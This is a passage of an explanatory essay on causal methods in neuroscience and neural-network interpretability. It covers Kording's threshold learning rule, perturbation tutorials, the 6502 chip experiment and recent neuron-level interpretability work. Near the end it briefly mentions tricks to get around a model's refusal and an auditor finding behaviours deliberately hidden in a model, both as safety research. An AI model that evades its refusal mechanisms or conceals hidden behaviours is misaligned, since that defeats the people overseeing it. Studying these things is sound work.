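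Suppose that the average reward is 0.8 when a neuron fires and 0.4 when it doesn't. The difference of 0.4 mixes the neuron's own effect with the effects of everything else that was active. Now consider only moments when its input barely reached the threshold or barely missed it. The rest of the network is in nearly the same state in both cases, so if the average rewards are 0.62 and 0.59, the neuron's effect is about 0.03. (These numbers are invented.)

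To make the comparison, the neuron has to register how strongly its inputs drove it, whether it fired, and what reward followed. It can then use its estimated effect, β, to adjust each synaptic weight w:

change in w ∝ β × (change in the chance of firing per unit change in w)

If firing increases reward, the neuron strengthens the synapses that make it fire, and if firing reduces reward, it weakens them.

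Lansdell and Kording tested this in simulated networks whose neurons received correlated noise. With two neurons and almost no correlation, learning from the plain difference in reward worked well and took a more direct path to the solution. At a correlation of 0.5, the plain method sometimes never reached the solution, while the threshold method did. In wider networks, the plain method's error varied by three orders of magnitude as the correlation changed, while the threshold method's error stayed roughly constant except at a correlation of 0.99. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, however, the threshold method's estimates became a poor guide to learning. Lansdell and Kording expect the threshold method to be much slower than backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training artificial networks.

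The idea that brains do this is a conjecture. Some of the rule's requirements match known physiology. Cortical neurons often fire irregularly, and inputs just below the threshold can change synapses. But the rule predicts no change when the input is far above the threshold, while many models of real synapses do. Lansdell and Kording found that one version of their rule still worked without this restriction. There is a larger gap in the evidence about the reward signal, which would have to affect a synapse differently depending on whether the neuron had fired. They cite some evidence that chemical signals in the visual cortex can change whether a synapse strengthens or weakens, but they know of none about how such signals interact with a neuron's closeness to threshold.

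Songbirds may solve the problem differently. In zebra finches, one brain area appears to inject random variation into another, which gives the receiving neurons something close to a randomised experiment. This approach needs special wiring that the threshold method would not require.

### The Neuromatch tutorials

Kording, Ari Benjamin and Tony Liu wrote a day of lessons on network causality for Neuromatch Academy. Students simulate small networks, so they know the true connections and can see when each method fails. *Tutorial 1* starts with perturbation. Students first set one simulated neuron to 0 or 1 and measure the average change in a second neuron, getting 0.99 when the true effect is 1. They then build a six-neuron network and set every neuron to a random 0 or 1 at every other time step. Comparing the activity that follows a 1 with the activity that follows a 0 recovers the connections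 almost perfectly.

This works even though the students perturb all the neurons at once, because they choose each neuron's value independently. Neuron A is 1 equally often whether B is 0 or 1, so B's effects average out. A flash of light confounds the effects of A and B because it drives them together.

In *Tutorial 2*, Benjamin, Liu and Kording next have students estimate the connections without perturbations, by correlating each neuron's activity with every neuron's activity one step later. The resulting table has a correlation of 0.96 with the true connections in the six-neuron network, but 0.36 in a network of 100 neurons. Averaging neurons into groups, as a brain scanner does, brings no noticeable improvement. Students also consider whether verbs such as "regulates", "underlies" and "encodes" imply a claim about what an intervention would do.

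In *Tutorial 3*, Benjamin, Liu and Kording move on to regression, which adjusts for the other recorded neurons. When all 50 neurons in a network are recorded, the regression estimates correlate with the true connections at 0.865, compared with 0.703 for plain correlation. The comparison is uneven, because the code computes the higher figure for the inputs to one neuron and the lower one for the whole network. Students then hide some of the neurons and see how the estimates change when regression can no longer adjust for them. They learn the day's remaining method, instrumental variables, after seeing why they might need it.

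Other teachers have reused the material, as in Blohm Lab's *Correlation vs. Causality*, which adapts the two-neuron exercise. An online lesson called *Causality* covers the experimental side, including how to keep housing differences from distorting a mouse feeding study. The lesson has no listed author or organisation, so it is unclear whether it comes from Kording's Community for Rigor.

### Objections to perturbing one part at a time

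Some neuroscientists think this approach gives too much weight to what happens when someone makes a neuron fire. In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, objects to treating neurons as dominoes that knock one another over. Whether a neuron fires also depends on its connections and current threshold, which depend on the animal's history and goals. Peter Tse of Dartmouth College calls such conditions "criterial causes". If an animal learns that a tone predicts a reward and later that it predicts punishment, the same signal from the auditory cortex first leads it to approach and later to withdraw.

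This is a problem for average effects. If stimulating certain neurons made approach 30 percentage points more likely before the change and 30 points less likely after it, the average effect would be zero, even though the neurons affected the behavior both times. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge in their first tutorial that effects can depend on conditions, and say that they consider only averages. Researchers can measure the effect separately in each situation, but a brain encounters a great many of them in ordinary life.

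The objection is weaker against the definition of causation by intervention. Someone could in principle change a synapse or a threshold from outside and see what happens, so criterial causes are also causes in Kording's sense. Mitchell and Tse have a stronger case about what neuroscientists choose to study.

Aliya Rumana, a philosopher at the University of Texas at El Paso, thinks that Jones and Kording overestimate the problem, because researchers mostly learn how neurons respond by changing the task, not the brain. In Rumana's example, brain scans linked stopping a movement to a region of the frontal cortex, and researchers then proposed a short pathway through which that region could cancel the movement in time. By Jones and Kording's standard, the scans alone don't show whether the region mediates the stopping, because changing the task affects many regions and a different one might stop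 the movement.

Another difficulty is that neurons can substitute for one another. World Wide's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, the abstract of a talk, criticises manipulating one node and watching another. If either of two neurons can produce a behaviour alone, silencing one doesn't change the behaviour, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Silencing both would reveal the mistake. Game theorists share credit by averaging what each player adds to every possible group, which would give each of these neurons half the credit. But the number of groups doubles with every added neuron, so testing them all is possible only in small systems.

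Bence Ölveczky, a Harvard biologist, raises a broader doubt in The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026). He could follow signals step by step through the retina and the song areas of a zebra finch's brain, but many complex behaviours have not been explained that way. Understanding them may require a different idea of what understanding means.

Kording does not seem to have answered these critics directly, but he and his coauthors concede part of their case. Lepperød and colleagues say that effects measured between pairs of neurons can't meaningfully describe a circuit whose neurons are strongly nonlinear. Jones and Kording want testable theories that can handle circular causality, in which neurons influence one another in loops. Researchers would still need perturbations to test such theories, because rival theories can fit the same recordings.

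## From brains to chips and artificial neural networks

Nobody understands a mouse's brain well enough to say whether a perturbation experiment has explained it, but engineers know what every part of a computer chip does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried neuroscience's standard methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

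Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Their wiring diagram was accurate enough to simulate the chip running Atari games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an animal, though they simulated only the first ten seconds, while the games were starting up.

### Damaging and recording the chip

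Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. In 1,565 cases every game did, and in 1,560 cases none did. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

A neuroscientist who got such results from a brain might announce the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition. A game fails if it needs the damaged operation before its first picture appears, and a fourth game might need the same operation.

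They also compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, much as visual neurons do, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting the brightness. The likely confounder is the stage of the game, which affects which transistors are active and which colours appear.

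Granger causality, computed between averaged signals from five parts of the chip, gave mixed results. It correctly indicated that the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals, influences the registers, which hold the numbers in use. But in Donkey Kong it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it failed to detect that the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, influences the other registers. Without knowing the chip's design, nobody could have told the correct results from the wrong ones.

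### Why a causal effect may not be an explanation

Correlation failed to reveal causes in the brightness curves and the wrong Granger results. The damage experiments did reveal causes, since disabling one of the 186 transistors stops one game and leaves the other two running. But this doesn't show what the transistor's circuit computes.

When a circuit adds two one-bit numbers, the last digit of the sum is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 raises that digit by 1 when the second input is 0 and lowers it by 1 when the second input is 1. If the second input is 1 half the time, the average effect is zero. Trying all four combinations of inputs shows exactly what the circuit does, while damaging it shows only that some programs need it.

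Even a complete list of effects can fall short of an explanation. The 6502 adds eight-bit numbers, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of inputs. Someone could record the output for every pair in a table without noticing that the circuit adds. If they noticed after a few hundred pairs, they could replace the table with a short rule and predict the rest.

The chip results are therefore evidence against damaging single parts during a complicated behaviour, but not against perturbation in general. Jonas and Kording say that their damage experiments would have been far more informative if they had controlled the code the chip ran, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in this way, because even simple tasks involve attention, perception and movement at once.

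Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains. A typical neuron has thousands of times more inputs than a transistor, and brains can compensate for damage. They also describe what they tested as the "naïve use" of these methods, so a more careful analyst might have learned more. But the chip should have been the easier case, since it has only one type of transistor, it has no randomness, and experimenters can reach every part of it.

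Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, considers trained networks a better test than a chip because their units, like neurons, add up weighted inputs from many others, and because the networks learn their tasks. Lindsay also warns that researchers who test a method on a system they already understand may credit the method with an answer they partly supplied. This can't explain the failures on the chip, where prior knowledge should have made the methods look better.

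Lindsay would instead judge a method by whether it produces hypotheses that survive new experiments. Measuring how selectively single cells respond, a favourite method in neuroscience, has done poorly in artificial networks. Several studies that Lindsay reviews found that highly selective units matter less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would expect, and strong selectivity can even be associated with worse performance.

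### Whether a trained network has a short description

When Lillicrap and Kording published *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), researchers could inspect every weight of an image-recognition network but could not explain how it told a cat from a dog. Such a network and its training can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students readily understand, but after training its knowledge is stored in millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people understand these networks best through the rules by which they learn. They suspect the same is true of brains and advise neuroscientists to study learning and development.

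They think the weights are hard to understand because what the network learned may not compress into a short description. By their account, a player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Each new rule helps a little but leaves much of good play unexplained. They expect object recognition to be similar. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and they know similar facts about perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them.

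Part of the case for Go rests on the number of possible games. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that about 10^1600 games are reasonably probable, so a rule that excludes half of them barely helps. But a game that can unfold in a vast number of ways can still have a short perfect strategy. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, a simple calculation identifies the winning moves however large the heaps are. Two other findings are better evidence. People have tried for centuries to distil Go into books, with limited success, and engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. These findings show that nobody had found a short description, but one could still exist.

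The argument is also incomplete without a distinction between the information a network stores and how it uses that information. A dictionary can't be compressed into a page, but one sentence about alphabetical order explains how to find any word in it. A network might likewise store millions of unrelated facts and retrieve them all in much the same way. Lillicrap and Kording would probably not accept a short description of the retrieval method as a full explanation, because they want a description from which a programmer could build a comparable network without training it. That standard is demanding for someone who only wants to know why a network made a particular mistake.

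The training code doesn't meet that standard either, because it produces a working network only together with the training data, which contain the same incompressible facts. The same code also produces different networks from different data, so it can't explain why one of them misclassifies a particular image.

Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that they could be wrong and that researchers might one day find a compact language for describing trained networks. They wrote that the effort should start with artificial networks, where any experiment is possible. Lindsay thinks it reasonable to expect at least some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activities, and adds that a thorough failure to find one would be important news for neuroscience.

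### What full access changes

Hidden common inputs, the main obstacle in brain recordings, matter much less in an artificial network. Researchers can record every unit, alter any of them, and run the same input twice, once with the alteration and once without. But they can still be misled if they look only at correlations.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to set out what each kind of evidence supports. They, not Kording, apply it to language models. Their main example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If the activity in one layer predicts whether the model will refuse, that layer contains information about refusal. But the model may not use that information, because something in an earlier layer could influence both the activity and the refusal.

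If researchers change the activity and the model refuses more often, they have shown that the activity has a causal effect on refusal for the prompts they tested. The effect may not hold for a new trick designed to get around refusal. Other mechanisms in the model may also produce refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that this activity is necessary.

Joshi and colleagues consider a third kind of claim, about what would have happened on a particular prompt if something had been different, to be largely unverifiable without further assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for a specific alteration, because researchers can rerun the prompt with that alteration and see what happens. It is fair for claims about concepts. To find out whether a model would have refused "if it had recognised the request as harmful", researchers must change only that recognition, and they usually can't be sure they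 have.

An alteration can also push a network into a state that it would never enter on its own. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when the text or image concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, and forced it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes, but such an extreme setting is weak evidence about what the pattern does in ordinary use. The chip experiment has a similar weakness, because Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by holding it permanently on, which may do damage that removing it would not.

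Several explanations may also fit the same observations. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of three-digit numbers in which the colour of the ink went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, which they could have achieved by reading either the shapes or the colours. When the researchers edited single digits so that colour and shape disagreed, the networks' answers differed from shape-based answers in 26% of cases, exactly as often as colour-based answers would. More images of the original kind could not have revealed this, just as longer recordings can't reveal a hidden input.

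Khanzadeh and colleagues then used a procedure that lists candidate explanations, picks an edit for which they predict different results, and discards those that predict the wrong one. It stops when the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted edit, which took 13.6 edits per image on average. The guarantee holds only if the true explanation was on the list. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could still stop and wrongly report success. Twenty more random edits exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

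As in neuroscience, the wording of results is a problem in interpretability research. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this to immature terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. They also cite work showing that automatically written descriptions of a network's features can score well even when the structure is random. A high score is therefore informative only if a random network scores much lower.

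### Neurons with one main job

Interpretability researchers have since found more order inside trained networks than Lillicrap and Kording could point to in 2019. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network that seems only to be memorising examples abruptly begins to solve new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as if a short rule had replaced a long list. This is consistent with the 2019 argument, which allows for short descriptions where the task is simple. Beckmann and Queloz stress that such mechanisms coexist with memorised text and crude rules of thumb.

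A more direct challenge comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that it is mostly a misreading to think networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers had believed this for years, citing a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of cases have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

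Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Differences in models, tools and definitions probably contribute to the gap, so it doesn't measure how much clearer networks have become.

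Knowing what makes a neuron fire is also not enough to understand what it does, as the brightness-tuned transistors showed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. One neuron promotes the word "John" in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

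Their results on factual knowledge are relevant to the balloon example. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. The knowledge is spread out, as Lillicrap and Kording expected, but people can still interpret much of it.

The full description may still be very long. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argue that short descriptions can predict when neurons fire and that only a few neurons matter at a time. In one model they kept the 320 most active of every 4,096 neurons in the parts they tested and set the rest to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The writer inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed under the same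 limit on added error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, so larger models become sparser without becoming shorter to describe.

An average error can also hide rare failures. Another forum writer, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Neurons that contribute little on ordinary text might matter a lot in those situations. Joshi and colleagues list earlier findings that failed in this way, including edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question.

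Lillicrap and Kording complained in 2019 that inspecting networks did not help engineers improve them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report some practical uses, though for safety work rather than better performance. Single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, but they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. The researchers in these studies did not try to build a comparable network by hand from its description, so the 2019 standard remains unmet.

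### Kording's turn to simulation

Kording's recent statements are mostly about brains. In *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists* (October 2026), he disagreed with an analysis of the philosophy of NeuroAI, the field that studies brains and artificial networks together. In philosophy, quietists decline to propose theories on a disputed question.

According to the notes for an episode of the Juan Benet Podcast, Kording expects the most progress from mapping the brain's connections in molecular detail and writing software, including simulations, that reproduces its computation. In 2019, he and Lillicrap instead advised researchers who map neural wiring to concentrate on large-scale anatomy and recurring circuits, because learning probably determines which exact neurons connect. The two positions are compatible if the aim is now a model that runs, whether or not anyone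 can summarise it.

The 6502 is a partial precedent. Jonas and Kording could simulate it accurately because they had its wiring diagram and knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. They wrote in 2017 that neuroscientists had no technique for reconstructing how each neuron responds to its inputs, and the molecular detail would have to supply this. A successful simulation would let researchers perturb any neuron, though they would still have to work out what the effects meant, as with the chip. Kording's University of Pennsylvania profile lists simulating complete nervous systems among his aims, beginning with the worm *C. elegans*.
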